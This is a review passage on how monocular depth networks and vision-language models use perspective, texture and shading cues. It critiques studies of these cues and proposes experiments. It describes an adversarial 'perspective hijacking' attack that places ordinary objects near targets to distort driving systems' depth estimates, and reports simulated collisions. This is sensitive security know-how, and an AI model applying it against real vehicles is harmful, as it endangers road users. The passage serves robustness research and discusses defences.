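They call this perspective hijacking because they think the added object corrupts the perspective cues that a network uses to estimate the target's distance. Their experiments show large changes in estimated depth, but it is much less clear that perspective causes them. The added objects often resemble the target, so a network might simply treat two similar things as one.

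### What the saliency maps show

The idea came from illusions in which surrounding patterns make people misjudge the length or slope of parallel lines. To see whether depth networks also rely on perspective, Zheng and colleagues computed saliency maps for MonoDepth2, a successor to the MonoDepth network that van Dijk and de Croon tested. A saliency map gives each pixel of the input image a score for its influence on some output, in this case the target's estimated depth:

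S(u,v) = Σ ∂D(uₜ,vₜ) / ∂I(u,v)

I(u,v) is the input image at pixel (u,v), D is the depth map, and the sum runs over all pixels (uₜ,vₜ) of the target. A high score means that a slight change to that input pixel would greatly change the target's estimated depth.

Zheng and colleagues show maps for two scenes. When the target is a road sign, the pavement and the distant trees along the horizon score highest. When the target is a car, the road and a building beside it score highest. They conclude that the network relies on perspective, because the road's edges converge and the building's window frames add vertical lines. Together, these lines form a kind of grid.

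The maps do not fully support that conclusion, because a score shows that a pixel matters but not why. A strip of pavement contains converging edges, slabs that look smaller with distance, and the ground on which nearby objects stand. The horizon would also score highly if the network used it to work out the camera's tilt, which any depth estimate based on where objects touch the ground requires. Zheng and colleagues also count the blurred, low-contrast look of the distant trees as a perspective cue, a definition so broad that almost any salient background would support the hypothesis.

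The method also has technical limits. It replaces the network with a linear approximation, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) explains. Such an approximation is reliable only for small changes, and putting a clump of grass on the pavement is a large change. Effects can also cancel, because the formula adds up signed derivatives. If brightening a kerb pixel raises the estimated depth of one half of a sign and lowers that of the other half by the same amount, the pixel scores zero. A later method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one so that the scores sum to the full difference in output, though it still scores pixels rather than depth cues.

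### Which pixels a depth network needs

Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, had earlier asked how few pixels a network needs to produce nearly the same depth map. They multiplied the image by a mask M, whose values lie between 0 (remove the pixel) and 1 (keep it), and looked for the mask that minimizes

difference between N(I) and N(I ⊗ M) + λ × average value of M

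N is the depth network, and ⊗ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the depth map close to the original, and the second rewards removing pixels. A larger λ gives a sparser mask. Adjusting each mask value directly produced noisy results, so Hu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the mask from the image.

For indoor photographs, Hu and colleagues chose a setting that keeps about 36 per cent of the pixels. When one network was given only those pixels, its root-mean-square error rose by more than a third, from 0.555 to 0.758. That is a far smaller loss of accuracy than one might expect with most of the picture removed. Keeping only strong edges, by using an ordinary edge map as the mask, gave less accurate estimates than the learned mask did.

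In KITTI street scenes, nearly every mask highlighted the area around the vanishing point, which seems to agree with the saliency maps. Hu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The vanishing point may be a strong cue to the layout of the scene, or training may have given distant areas more weight because errors there tend to be larger in metres. For example, a 10 per cent error is 1 metre at a distance of 10 metres and 6 metres at 60. They suggest both could be true, if networks learn to use vanishing points because those areas count for more in training.

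A third possibility is that the mask keeps the distant area because it has to preserve the whole depth map, and a network can hardly estimate the depth of far-off trees if the mask removes them. The saliency maps of Zheng and colleagues don't have this problem, because they concern a single target.

The masks are also evidence that the networks do not simply rely on converging lines. In one scene, the mask keeps a guard rail but leaves out the white line on the road, although both have strong edges and run into the distance. Hu and colleagues do not know why. They also found that masks often keep the whole inside of small objects, and conjecture that networks recognize the objects and use their size. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into images, changing a car's size alone did not change its estimated distance. This gives the conjecture little support, although they tested different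 networks.

### The attack and what it assumes

The attacker has a collection of ordinary objects and a set of positions and orientations in which each could stand. The objective is to find the combination that changes the target's estimated depth most:

maximize Σ |D(u,v) − D′(u,v)|

D is the depth map of the original scene, D′ is the depth map with the object added, and the sum covers the target's pixels. Because of the absolute value, it doesn't matter whether the target moves nearer or further away. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot predict which will happen.

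In this black-box attack, the attacker can see the network's depth maps but not its inner workings. Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the camera's focal length, position and orientation, and has 3D models of the objects. Seeing the depth maps is itself a considerable advantage, since a carmaker has no reason to publish them, but Zheng and colleagues point to a hacker who managed to display a Tesla's depth output.

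Without the model's parameters, the attacker cannot compute gradients, so a program erases part of the image, fills the gap with plausible background and records how much the target's estimated depth changes. This is better evidence of influence than the original saliency maps, because erasing part of the image changes it about as much as adding an object does. The program then renders objects into the photograph with matching light and shadows, and searches for the placement with the strongest effect that is physically possible and allowed by traffic rules.

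The attack method scores each candidate by its average effect over five successive frames and five variations in lighting. An illusion that depended on one exact viewpoint would score badly, because the car moves between frames. When Zheng and colleagues left out the averaging over motion, the effect on a moving vehicle was more than 3 metres weaker on average.

### How far the estimates moved

Across 500 KITTI scenes, the attack changed the target's estimated depth by an average of 14.75 metres. This figure is the basis for the paper's main claim that the attack raises the mean depth error by over 14 metres. The median change was 19.68 metres for trees, 16.59 for buildings, 14.87 for bushes, 11.18 for vehicles and 10.15 for traffic signs.

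"Error" is misleading here because Zheng and colleagues compare the network's estimate after the attack with its estimate before it, not with the true distance. If a network put a tree at 50 metres when it was 40 metres away, and an added object moved the estimate to 40, this measure would record an error of 10 metres.

Measuring in metres also makes changes in the estimated distance of faraway targets look large, as the example of the tilted camera showed. Trees and buildings are often far away, and their distance seldom affects driving. *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier work for choosing such targets. The results for vehicles matter more, and a change of 11 metres could be dangerous if the vehicle was close.

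Zheng and colleagues then tested the scenes they had made for MonoDepth2 on two other networks, DepthHints and ManyDepth. The average change was smaller than for MonoDepth2, by about 2 metres for DepthHints and about 3 metres for ManyDepth. The attack evidently doesn't depend on the parameters of one network. But all three networks learned in similar ways, without measured depth, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

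Chen and colleagues used an image generator to paint natural-looking objects into 459 KITTI scenes, in places that strongly influenced the target's estimated depth. When the depth network's gradients guided the objects' appearance, one object increased MonoDepth2's estimate of the target's distance by 17 per cent and four objects increased it by 59 per cent. Without this guidance, the added objects changed the estimate by between 0 and −4 per cent.

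This need not contradict the claim that ordinary objects are enough, because Chen and colleagues average signed changes. If half the objects made the target appear 30 per cent nearer and half made it appear 30 per cent further away, their average would be zero, but the measure in *π-Jack* would show a large effect. They also did not search for the best position and orientation of an ordinary object. Their result does suggest that an ordinary object in an influential place has no consistent effect in either direction.

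They also tested Depth Anything, which the *π-Jack* experiments did not include. With steering, one object increased the model's estimates by 12 per cent and four objects by 29 per cent, about half the four-object effect on MonoDepth2. Added objects can therefore distort a depth foundation model's estimates, at least when an optimization procedure shapes the objects' appearance.

### Test sites and simulated streets

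Zheng and colleagues also placed real objects in 200 real scenes, at dedicated test sites and on closed roads under construction. The estimates changed by an average of 10.14 metres, and the pattern across targets and objects resembled the one in the edited images. This rules out faulty rendering as the main cause. Photographing each scene twice without the object, as He and colleagues did with their two clean cameras, would have helped show how much the estimates vary without it.

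Zheng and colleagues ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated district of Tokyo. In streets without traffic, the added objects led to improper lane changes in 63.4 per cent of cases and abrupt braking in 55.0 per cent, and in 23.9 per cent the car left its course and hit something. With traffic, the car collided with vehicles or pedestrians in 42.4 per cent of cases. None of these errors or collisions occurred without the attack.

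But Autoware relied on BEVDet, which detects objects in 3D from several cameras, not on MonoDepth2 or either of the other two depth networks. BEVDet estimates depth internally, so the added objects may well have disturbed that estimate, but the accident rates don't show that they did. The comparison runs also had no added objects. Putting the same objects in arbitrary places would have shown whether the search mattered or whether BEVDet simply performs badly with a ladder by the road.

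A similar doubt applies to two further tests. The average precision of MonoCon, a 3D vehicle detector, fell from 91 to 20 per cent at the most lenient threshold, and the overlap between a road-finding network's output and the true road fell from 0.942 to 0.867. Networks of these kinds normally take a photograph as input, not a depth map, so the added object could have confused them directly rather than through an incorrect depth map.

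### Defences

Zheng and colleagues tried two forms of adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples of the attack. In the conventional form, they added 100 attack objects to the training video. These networks learn by comparing successive frames, so in the second form they added the object only to the later frame and required the depth to agree with the earlier one. This discourages the network from settling on a depth that is consistent between frames but wrong in both.

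The following table shows the average change in the target's depth in metres.

| Network | No defence | Conventional training | Object in later frame only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | 14.75 | 13.87 | 12.33 |
| DepthHints | 12.82 | 10.93 | 9.91 |
| ManyDepth | 11.30 | 9.61 | 8.72 |

Even the better method removed only 16 to 23 per cent of the effect. Zheng and colleagues attribute this limited improvement to the small number of training examples, which seems plausible, though they did not test whether more would help. They also suggest using a separate program to detect suspicious images and adding laser or radar sensors. These sensors measure distance directly, so a tree's resemblance to a clump of grass would not affect a laser scanner.

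### Altered perspective or mistaken grouping

Zheng and colleagues chose objects that look ordinary. They also looked for a structure similar to the target's, a similar texture, and extension over some distance, but did not require all three. Choosing objects that resemble the target makes sense if the network groups the two together and gives them similar depths, but the resemblance has no obvious role if the attack works by altering the scene's perspective.

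Their own account contains both ideas. They write that a network might "mistakenly associate or merge" the object with the target, and they call the result hijacked perspective. They attribute the large effect on trees to poles resembling trunks and grass resembling foliage, and they say vehicles and signs are harder to attack partly because of mismatched colours and textures. Both explanations rely on grouping. In one example, a ladder makes a distant tree appear almost as close as the ladder, as grouping would predict.

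Other results fit altered perspective at least as well as grouping. A single barrier pole changed the estimated depth of a large part of a building, and an object's size was only weakly related to the strength of its effect. Some objects changed the target's estimated depth without touching it in the image, although this doesn't rule out grouping, since people readily group similar things that are some distance apart.

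One outdoor scene may need neither explanation. A warning sign hid the base of a tree, and the tree's estimated distance increased. Zheng and colleagues think the tree blended with a more distant one behind it. But hiding the base also raises the lowest visible point of the trunk towards the horizon. A network that relies on ground contact, the cue van Dijk and de Croon identified, would place the tree further away for that reason alone.

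Zheng and colleagues worked out their explanation after seeing the results. If the target moved nearer, they said the object had created a false perspective, and if it moved further away, they said the object had disrupted the true one, so no result could have contradicted them. They had no comparison group of objects chosen for being unlike the target. They also averaged results by target and by object separately, so readers can't tell whether grass affects trees more than it affects cars.

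### An experiment to separate them

An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by varying likeness and geometry independently. In rendered scenes, the experimenter could keep the target fixed and fully visible, including its base, and change only the added object.

| Added object | Prediction if the network groups | Prediction if perspective changes |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the target, with no misleading lines | Target moves towards the object's depth | Little change |
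| Unlike the target, with lines that suggest a false vanishing point | Little change | Target moves in the direction the lines imply |
| Resembles the target, first nearer than it, then further away | Target moves nearer, then further away | No such reversal |

A plain box the same size as the roadside object would show how much any new object changes the distance estimate. The scene should also contain a comparison object that is as far away as the target but looks nothing like it. If the network groups objects by likeness, the comparison object's estimated distance should stay the same. If the roadside object has changed the apparent layout of the whole scene, the estimates for both the target and the comparison object should change. The experimenter would have to record signed changes, because absolute ones would hide the reversal.

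Much of the software for this already exists. In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) rendered 13,693 variations of 38 scenes, changing one aspect at a time, and tested nine recent models, including Depth Anything V2 and DepthPro. Their software can swap an object's material, or replace the background while keeping the object in exactly the same position relative to the camera. Swapping materials noticeably changed many of the models' depth estimates even though the shapes stayed the same, so surface texture still affects newer systems.

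The benchmark has no driving scenes, however, and it never changes two aspects together, which the experiment needs to do. Its scoring would also have to change, because Nugent and colleagues fit the scale for each object, and for some models an added constant as well, using only that object's pixels. If a model moved an entire tree from 40 metres to 20 without distorting its shape, the fit would remove the error. Fitting to the rest of the scene, excluding the target and the added object, would preserve the error.

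## Foreshortening: judging the slant of a textured surface

Models may use texture to judge slant, the angle by which a surface is turned away from facing the camera. That could be why swapping materials changed depth estimates in the tests by Nugent and colleagues. This cue works well on round dots or pebbles but can be badly wrong on bricks or wood grain, and people can print patterns that deliberately give a false slant.

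### From circle to ellipse

Take a sheet of paper that faces the camera and has a round dot on it, 2 centimetres across. If the top of the sheet tips backwards by an angle s, the dot's width across the page stays the same. Its height on the paper is still 2 centimetres, but only 2 × cos s of that lies across the line of sight. The dot appears in the image as an ellipse, and as long as it is small compared with its distance from the camera,

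short axis / long axis = cos s

At a slant of 60 degrees, a round dot appears as an ellipse whose short axis is half as long as its long axis, a ratio of one half. A program set up to treat the dot as round can measure this ratio and calculate the slant, s = arccos(ratio).

The cue is weak for small slants. Tipping the sheet by 10 degrees shortens the dot by only 1.5 per cent, which a slight irregularity in the dot's shape would hide. Going from 60 to 70 degrees, by contrast, reduces the ratio from 0.50 to 0.34. A single ellipse also does not show whether the top of the sheet leans towards the camera or away from it.

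The texture gradient shows which end of the surface is further away, because the dots look smaller and more crowded towards that end. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels looks straight ahead from 1.5 metres above a floor of 30-centimetre tiles. In the image, a tile 3 metres ahead is 100 pixels wide and about 50 tall, and one 6 metres ahead is 50 wide and about 12 tall. Doubling the distance halves a tile's width and quarters its height, so about eight times as many tiles fit into the same area of the image.

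### Two assumptions and how to break them

In *Mixture models and the probabilistic structure of depth cues*, Knill (2003) names the two properties that make texture informative. A texture is isotropic if its statistics are the same in every direction along the surface, and homogeneous if they are the same everywhere on it. A texture of pebbles can be isotropic even if individual pebbles aren't round, as long as they are round on average, with no preferred direction.

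A program that can assume a texture is isotropic can estimate slant from a single patch of the surface. If it can assume only homogeneity, it has to compare how the texture elements change from patch to patch, which is much less precise. According to Knill, knowing that a texture is isotropic can cut the variance of the best possible estimate by a factor of ten to a hundred.

Many ordinary surfaces are not isotropic. A brick face 21.5 centimetres long and 6.5 high has a height-to-length ratio of 0.30, so a program that took bricks for foreshortened squares would give a wall seen head-on a slant of 72 degrees. *Surface Orientation from Texture Autocorrelation* (1989) describes a method that had assumed isotropy, under which directional textures "mimic the effects of projective foreshortening". Replacing that assumption with measurements of how each texture looks head-on significantly improved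 results on such textures, but those measurements are not available for an unknown surface in a single photograph.

The error is easy to calculate. If someone stretches a texture by a factor a along the direction of the slant, the ratio in the image becomes a × cos s, and a program that assumes isotropy infers

s′ = arccos(a × cos s)

| True slant | Stretch a | Ratio in the image | Inferred slant |
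|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.5 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 60° | 2 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 65° | 0.8 | 0.34 | 70° |
| 65° | 1.2 | 0.51 | 60° |
| 60° | 3 | 1.50 | 48°, turned sideways |

A surface facing the camera looks slanted by 60 degrees if its texture is squashed to half its height, and a surface slanted by 60 degrees seems to face the camera if its texture is stretched to twice its height. In the last row, the stretch more than cancels the foreshortening, so the dots appear taller than wide and the surface seems to turn left or right instead of tipping backwards.

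Stretching breaks isotropy but leaves the texture homogeneous. On the squashed print that faces the camera, all the ellipses have nearly the same size, so the gradient indicates no slant, while the shape of each ellipse indicates a slant of 60 degrees. An observer who compares patches could use this cue conflict to avoid the error. To remove the conflict, the printer would also have to make the dots smaller and closer together towards the top, which breaks homogeneity. The flat print can then match a slanted surface exactly from one viewpoint, as anamorphic paintings do.

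### What stretched textures do to people

Knill measured how strongly people assume isotropy. His subjects viewed two textured surfaces on a screen with one eye and judged which was more slanted. One surface had a slant of 65 degrees and a texture stretched or squashed along the slant. The other had an unstretched texture, and its slant varied until the two looked equally slanted.

Somebody who relied only on isotropy would make roughly the errors in the table. The subjects' errors were on average 70 per cent as large when the pictures covered 10 by 13 degrees of the visual field, and 19 per cent as large when the pictures were about twice as wide and high. For a texture squashed to 0.8, the formula predicts an error of about five degrees, so the subjects' errors would be about three and a half degrees with the small picture and one degree with the large one.

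A larger picture shows more of the gradient, so people might have relied more on changes in size. Knill checked this in a third experiment by making size and foreshortening indicate slightly different slants. People weighted foreshortening over size by about 3.4 to 1 in large pictures, not far from the 4 to 1 he had found earlier in small ones. He concludes that they interpreted the foreshortening itself differently. However, each experiment had only three or four subjects.

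His explanation is that people allow for two kinds of texture at once:

p(T | s) = φ × p_iso(T | s) + (1 − φ) × p_hom(T | s)

T stands for the shapes measured in the image, and φ is the share of textures in the world that are isotropic. The first term gives the probability of those shapes if the texture is isotropic, and the second gives it if the texture may have any stretch. The second can fit almost any picture, but it gives each one a low probability because it averages over so many possible stretches. The first term therefore dominates when isotropy fits reasonably well, but not when the gradient clearly contradicts it. Freeman's generic-view term comes from the same kind of averaging over things the observer doesn't need to know.

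The model also predicts that extreme stretching will mislead people less, because nobody would mistake the result for an isotropic texture. When Knill stretched textures by factors of up to 16, the errors leveled off and then shrank somewhat, but did not disappear. He suspects that blur and focus, which indicated a flat screen, kept the surfaces looking less slanted than they should have.

Discs drawn on an object can also distort judgements of length. In *The contributions of surface features and contour shapes to object slant perception*, Niimi (2023) drew foreshortened discs on the top surface of a box. Viewers overestimated the length of that surface's side, even when they had to judge the length of the line on the picture itself. Foreshortened discs outside the box did not have this effect, so people apparently apply the cue only to the object that carries the texture.

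A texture's irregularity can also affect how slanted a surface looks, independently of any stretch in the texture. *Anisotropic perception of slant from texture gradient* reviews experiments in which people judged surfaces textured with regular rectangles or circles to be more slanted than those with irregular grass-like prints or stones. It also cites evidence that random variation in the texture elements has no detectable effect on the judged depth of curved surfaces, so the effect of irregularity may depend on the task.

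### Polka dots and vision-language models

In *Anchored, Not Graded* (June 2026), Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues gave vision-language models this kind of task. Each image showed two flat surfaces covered in random polka dots and meeting at a fold, like an open greeting card. The images had no shading, colour or outline, so only the dots indicated the shape. The models had to give the slant in degrees, with negative numbers for a valley and positive numbers for a ridge.

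The images combined ten slants, ten fields of view and both directions of fold, with different random dots each time. Zhang and colleagues varied the slant relative to the line of sight through the middle of each surface (the optical slant) from 25 to 60 degrees, but asked for the slant relative to a plane facing the camera (the physical slant). The two differ by a quarter of the field of view, so measuring one ellipse is not enough to answer correctly. For example, with an optical slant of 45 degrees and a field of view of 40 degrees, the physical slant is 35 degrees for a ridge and 55 for a valley.

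Zhang and colleagues take their data on human performance from older experiments with similar images. People judged slant to be about 0.56 times its true value and told ridges from valleys 86 per cent of the time. At the narrowest field of view, 5 degrees, they were guessing.

Six families of open models, including Gemma 3, LLaMA 4 and Qwen2.5-VL, did far worse. Their answers clustered on a few numbers, usually 0, 45 or −45 degrees, and often a single number made up more than half of all answers. Median errors exceeded 40 degrees. Neither longer explanations of how dots change with slant nor four labelled example images made a consistent difference. Some models copied the number −23 from an example of the answer format.

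Twelve other models, most of them newer, also gave clustered answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45 degrees for 301 of 400 images, and Qwen3.6 answered 0 for 274. The GPT models' answers varied more but were still inaccurate. Across the twelve models, the answers explained an average of 4 per cent of the variation in true slant, and at most 16 per cent. The models identified the direction of the fold correctly 46 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Models released since then may do better.

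Zhang and colleagues call such answers anchored, as opposed to graded answers, which change with the slant even if they are always too low. People's answers are graded, and dividing them by 0.56 would roughly correct them. If a model answers −45 for most surfaces, no correction can recover the slant.

The small number of distinct answers is much better evidence of anchoring than the size of the errors. The true slants in the test average 42.5 degrees in either direction, so a model that always answered 0 would have a mean error of 42.5 degrees. So would a model that judged every angle perfectly but guessed at random between ridge and valley. The smallest Qwen2.5-VL model gave only three different answers to 400 images, and its mean error was 48.3 degrees, worse than if it had always answered that the surface was flat.

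### Seeing the dots or reporting the angle

A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers and the question to write the answer. The failure could arise in either part. Zhang and colleagues argue that the encoder captures the slant but the language model fails to report it.

Their main evidence is a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the slant from the numbers the encoder passes on. They fitted it on 2,000 images and tested it on 400 others, leaving the model unchanged. For the small Qwen model, the probe explained 83 per cent of the variation in slant, with a mean error of 14.5 degrees. For LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma, it explained 89 per cent, with errors of about 10 degrees. The predictions were also fine-grained, with more than 330 different values for 400 images.

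So the information reaches the language model, but Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that "the model knows the geometry but does not say it". The probe learned what the numbers meant from 2,000 labelled examples, which the language model did not have. In the Qwen encoder, a probe could predict optical slant almost perfectly after the first of 32 processing layers, which suggests that optical slant can be predicted from simple image statistics such as the shape and spacing of the dots. An encoder can pass on such statistics without interpreting them as a slanted surface. Running the probe on an untrained encoder would help show how much of its success depends on what the model has learned.

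Zhang and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on the task. After 100 passes through the training images, its mean error fell from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees, and its accuracy on ridges and valleys rose from chance to 96.8 per cent. The language side can evidently learn to report slant, at least in images like these.

They stress that some anchoring remained, because the trained model gave only 171 different answers. That is close to the ideal of 200, the number of different slants in the test. Up to ten answers still fell on one value, but this clustering was slight compared with the original 208.

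They speculate that language models struggle to express continuous quantities because they write numbers as strings of separate symbols. Their ridge-or-valley test counts against this as the full explanation, because the untrained models were still near chance and gave the same answer about 90 per cent of the time, even though the test requires only one of two words and no number. It seems more likely that the models never learned to relate the dots to the shape of a surface, whether in words or in degrees.

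They also suggest that models may give default answers when most of the usual cues are missing. Adding other cues would test this. Converging lines would be a good choice because polka dots contain none, and *Dominance of Orientation over Frequency in the Perception of 3-D Slant* reports that people's perception of shape depends on visible lines converging in perspective, whether or not the texture is homogeneous.

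All of these dots were round and evenly spread on average, so the cue was valid throughout. The experiment shows that the models make little use of the cue, but it did not test whether a stretched texture would mislead them. A model that outputs −45 whatever the dots look like would be hard to mislead by squashing the texture.

### Depth models on irregular textures

Models that estimate depth or surface direction at every pixel don't have to state an angle in words, so their results could be quite different from those of models that do. No known test gives such models deliberately stretched or unevenly spaced textures, though one may well exist.

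The nearest test is a task in *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covered in the section on occlusion. The task uses many kinds of texture on slanted planes, but it probes models' internal features instead of checking their depth maps. *DreamTexture* (2025), a method for recovering an object's shape from one image, was tested on simple shapes with shading alone, with added circles and with added wood grain. Errors were lowest with shading alone, and the textures caused some artefacts near edges. But wood grain differs from circles in more than having a dominant direction, so this test does not isolate the effect of isotropy.

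Depth models can't rigidly treat every texture as isotropic, or they would fail on every brick wall photographed head-on. They may have learned what brick walls usually look like, but that would not help with an unfamiliar print.

An experimenter could measure how much a surface-normal model relies on isotropy by filling the picture with a rendered plane and varying its true slant, s, and the stretch of its texture, a, independently. The model's estimates would then be compared with arccos(a × cos s), the slant implied by assuming that the texture is isotropic. As in Knill's experiments, the result would be a fraction, 0 if stretching had no effect and 1 if the model relied entirely on isotropy. Testing a relative depth model would require a second surface of known slant in the picture, because the model's depth scale is unknown and doubling it turns a slant of 45 degrees into one of 63.

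## Shading: bumps, dents and unknown light

Shading is the change in brightness across a surface. It shows the surface's slant only if the paint is even and the direction of the light is known, just as polka dots show slant only if they are round. Without both conditions, a bump, a dent and a flat painted sheet can all produce the same photograph, and which one a depth model predicts depends on which shapes and lights were common in its training pictures. The dark strip under a car that MonoDepth relied on is a shadow cast on the road, not shading in this sense.

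### One picture from a bump and a dent

The shading rule for ideally matte (Lambertian) surfaces has a compact form. Kunsberg and Zucker (2013), in *Characterizing Ambiguity in Light Source Invariant Shape from Shading*, write it as

I = ρ L · N

I is the brightness at a point, ρ is the albedo, and N is the surface normal, a vector of length 1. L points towards the light, and its length gives the light's strength. If L also has length 1, L · N is the cosine of the angle between them.

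Suppose the camera looks straight down at a surface whose height changes only from left to right, with slope p. Its normal is N = (−p, 0, 1)/√(1 + p²). Take an albedo of 1 and a light from the right, L = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The left side of a bump rises with a slope of 0.5, so its brightness is

(−0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8)/√1.25 = 0.447

If a dent replaces the bump and the light moves to the left, so that L = (−0.6, 0, 0.8), the left side falls with a slope of −0.5. Its brightness is (0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.8)/√1.25, which is 0.447 again, because the slope and the x-component of L have both changed sign and their product is the same.

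| Part of the surface | Bump lit from the right | Dent lit from the left | Dent lit from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.984 |
| Level ground around it | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Right side | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.447 |

A bump lit from the right and a dent lit from the left make the same picture. Anyone who knows that the light is on the right can rule out the dent, because a dent lit from the right would be bright on its left side.

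More than two shapes can fit the same shading. Kunsberg and Zucker show that a sphere and a saddle can have the same lines of equal brightness under suitably different lighting, and that a small curved patch can be interpreted as up to four different shapes in this way.

### Deep and shallow relief

Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille, in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, describe a whole family of surfaces that shading can't tell apart. If the true surface is f(x, y), then every surface

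λf(x, y) + μx + νy

can produce the same image. The number λ stretches or flattens the relief, while μ and ν tilt it. The light and the paint have to change as well. With λ = 0.5 and no tilt, the slope of 0.5 in the example becomes 0.25. The light becomes (1.2, 0, 0.8), which is 44 per cent stronger and arrives at 56 degrees from the line of sight instead of 37. The paint on the slopes has to be 8 per cent darker. The left side of the bump then has a brightness of 0.922 × (−0.25 × 1.2 + 0.8)/√1.0625 = 0.447, as before.

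The dent is the case λ = −1, in which the paint doesn't have to change at all.

Photographing the surface under more lights doesn't help if those lights are also unknown, because each light on the true surface has a counterpart on the flattened one. Small movements don't help either when perspective is negligible. Belhumeur and colleagues show nearly identical pictures of a flattened, a normal and an elongated head, turned by 7, 5 and 3.5 degrees respectively. The shadows also match as long as λ is positive, but cast shadows can distinguish a bump from a dent. A bump casts its shadow on the ground outside its outline, whereas the rim of a dent casts one inside the dent.

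Reversing a relief is a worse mistake for a depth model than flattening it. Before scoring a prediction, evaluators usually scale it and add a constant to fit the ground truth. In a picture of one surface, this would correct a relief predicted at half its true height, but with a positive scale factor it can't turn a dent into a bump.

### Painted shading

Paint can imitate all of this on a flat sheet. If the bump lit from the right has an albedo of 0.5, its left side has a brightness of 0.22 and its right side 0.49. A flat sheet under the same light matches it if the paint has an albedo of 0.28 on the left, 0.61 on the right and 0.5 around them. This breaks the assumption of even albedo. Moving the lamp to the other side would expose the trick, because the bright and dark sides of a real bump would swap and the painted ones would not, but a single photograph shows the scene under only one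 lighting. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, found that flat artworks that look three-dimensional to people also mislead depth models, a problem covered in the section on flat pictures.

Only a network that uses shading can be fooled by painted bumps, and there is evidence that networks do use it. Besides the losses of accuracy in *Cue3D*, there is an older cue-conflict test. *From Images to 3D Shape Attributes* (Fouhey, Gupta and Zisserman, 2016) trained a network on photographs of sculptures to judge properties such as whether an object has flat faces, then tested it on rendered hybrids of a sphere and a cube, with the shading of one shape inside the outline of the other. Changing the shading from sphere to cube inside a fixed outline moved the network's flatness score by 0.71 to 0.73, while changing the outline and keeping the shading moved it by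 only 0.14 to 0.15. But a dent is as curved as a bump, so a flatness score can't show which of the two a network would choose.

Fouhey and colleagues also explain why a network trained to minimise depth error might predict neither a bump nor a dent. If a surface is equally likely to be z = x² or z = −x², the guess with the smallest average squared error is z = 0, so the network would output a flat surface even though the true one is curved in either case.

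### A model with more than one answer

*Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion* (Han, Zickler and Nishino, 2024) presents a diffusion model that can return a bump on one run and a dent on the next for the same image. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a map of surface normals remains, so different random starts can end in different shapes.

The model works on squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Han and colleagues cut the training squares from about 8,000 rendered images of 400 matte objects under random lights, and added copies with the relief reversed. To interpret a whole image, a program processes all the squares together and adjusts neighbouring squares towards surfaces that join smoothly. It does this at several resolutions because, at a single resolution, it often got stuck on results with visible seams.

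Each bump or dent could still flip independently. The program therefore calculates which light direction best explains the shading in each square, sorts these directions into two groups and reverses the squares in the smaller group. One test image shows four circles, one of them shaded the opposite way to the other three. Four independent flips would allow 16 readings, but assuming a single light direction leaves two: one bump and three dents, or one dent and three bumps. These are also the two that people see. The rule requires one main light direction but doesn't favour light from above.

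For four such images, Han and colleagues drew 100 answers from their model and 100 from Wonder3D, which is built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The following table gives the distance between each model's answers and the ideal, an even split between the two shapes, so lower is better.

| Image | Wonder3D | Patch model | Patch model trained without reversed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four circles | 30.94 | 12.59 | 33.79 |
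| Nested rings | 38.96 | 29.96 | 39.56 |
| Star | 27.78 | 17.32 | 22.04 |
| Snake | 27.90 | 18.27 | 23.02 |

Wonder3D returned only one of the two shapes, or a nearly flat surface. The patch model returned both every time, but the word "emerges" in the paper's title slightly overstates this result. Without the reversed copies, the patch model did slightly worse than Wonder3D on the circles and the rings, so its advantage in those two cases came from copies that Han and colleagues had added for the purpose. They suspect that the original training set contained too many round objects that bulge outwards.

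Keeping both readings open also reduces accuracy somewhat. On photographs of seven real objects with measured normals, the version with reversed copies had larger errors on six. For a model frog, its median error was 21.5 degrees, compared with 15.6 for the version without the copies. These figures average the best five of 50 answers, which favors any model that produces both readings.

### Light from above

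Craters in satellite photographs can look like mountains, which may be because people tend to assume that light comes from above. If the sunlight comes from the bottom of the picture, a crater has the same shading as a mountain lit from the top.

Han and colleagues found signs of the same assumption in Wonder3D and Marigold, a depth model also built on Stable Diffusion. For two of the constructed images, both models tended to output dents where Depth Anything output bumps. The same difference appeared for a picture of cobbles lit from below. For two photographs of Martian craters, each of the three models gave only one interpretation, crater or mountain, while the patch model gave both.

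Han and colleagues also showed how a model could acquire this preference. They trained two versions of the patch model on the same shapes, without reversed copies. In the first version's training set, the light came equally from above and below, while in the second's it came from above in 80 per cent of the images. They then drew 50 answers from each version for a picture that looks like a dent if the light is above. The first version gave a balanced mixture of bumps and dents, and the second gave dents more often. Stable Diffusion's training photographs probably contain more light from above too. That would explain the results for Wonder3D and Marigold, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the cause.

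Developers sometimes build in such an assumption on purpose. *High-frequency shape recovery from shading by CNN and domain adaptation* (2021) reports that one image could yield either a convex or a concave shape, so the developers of its network kept the light on one side. A lamp on the other side would presumably make the network swap convex and concave.

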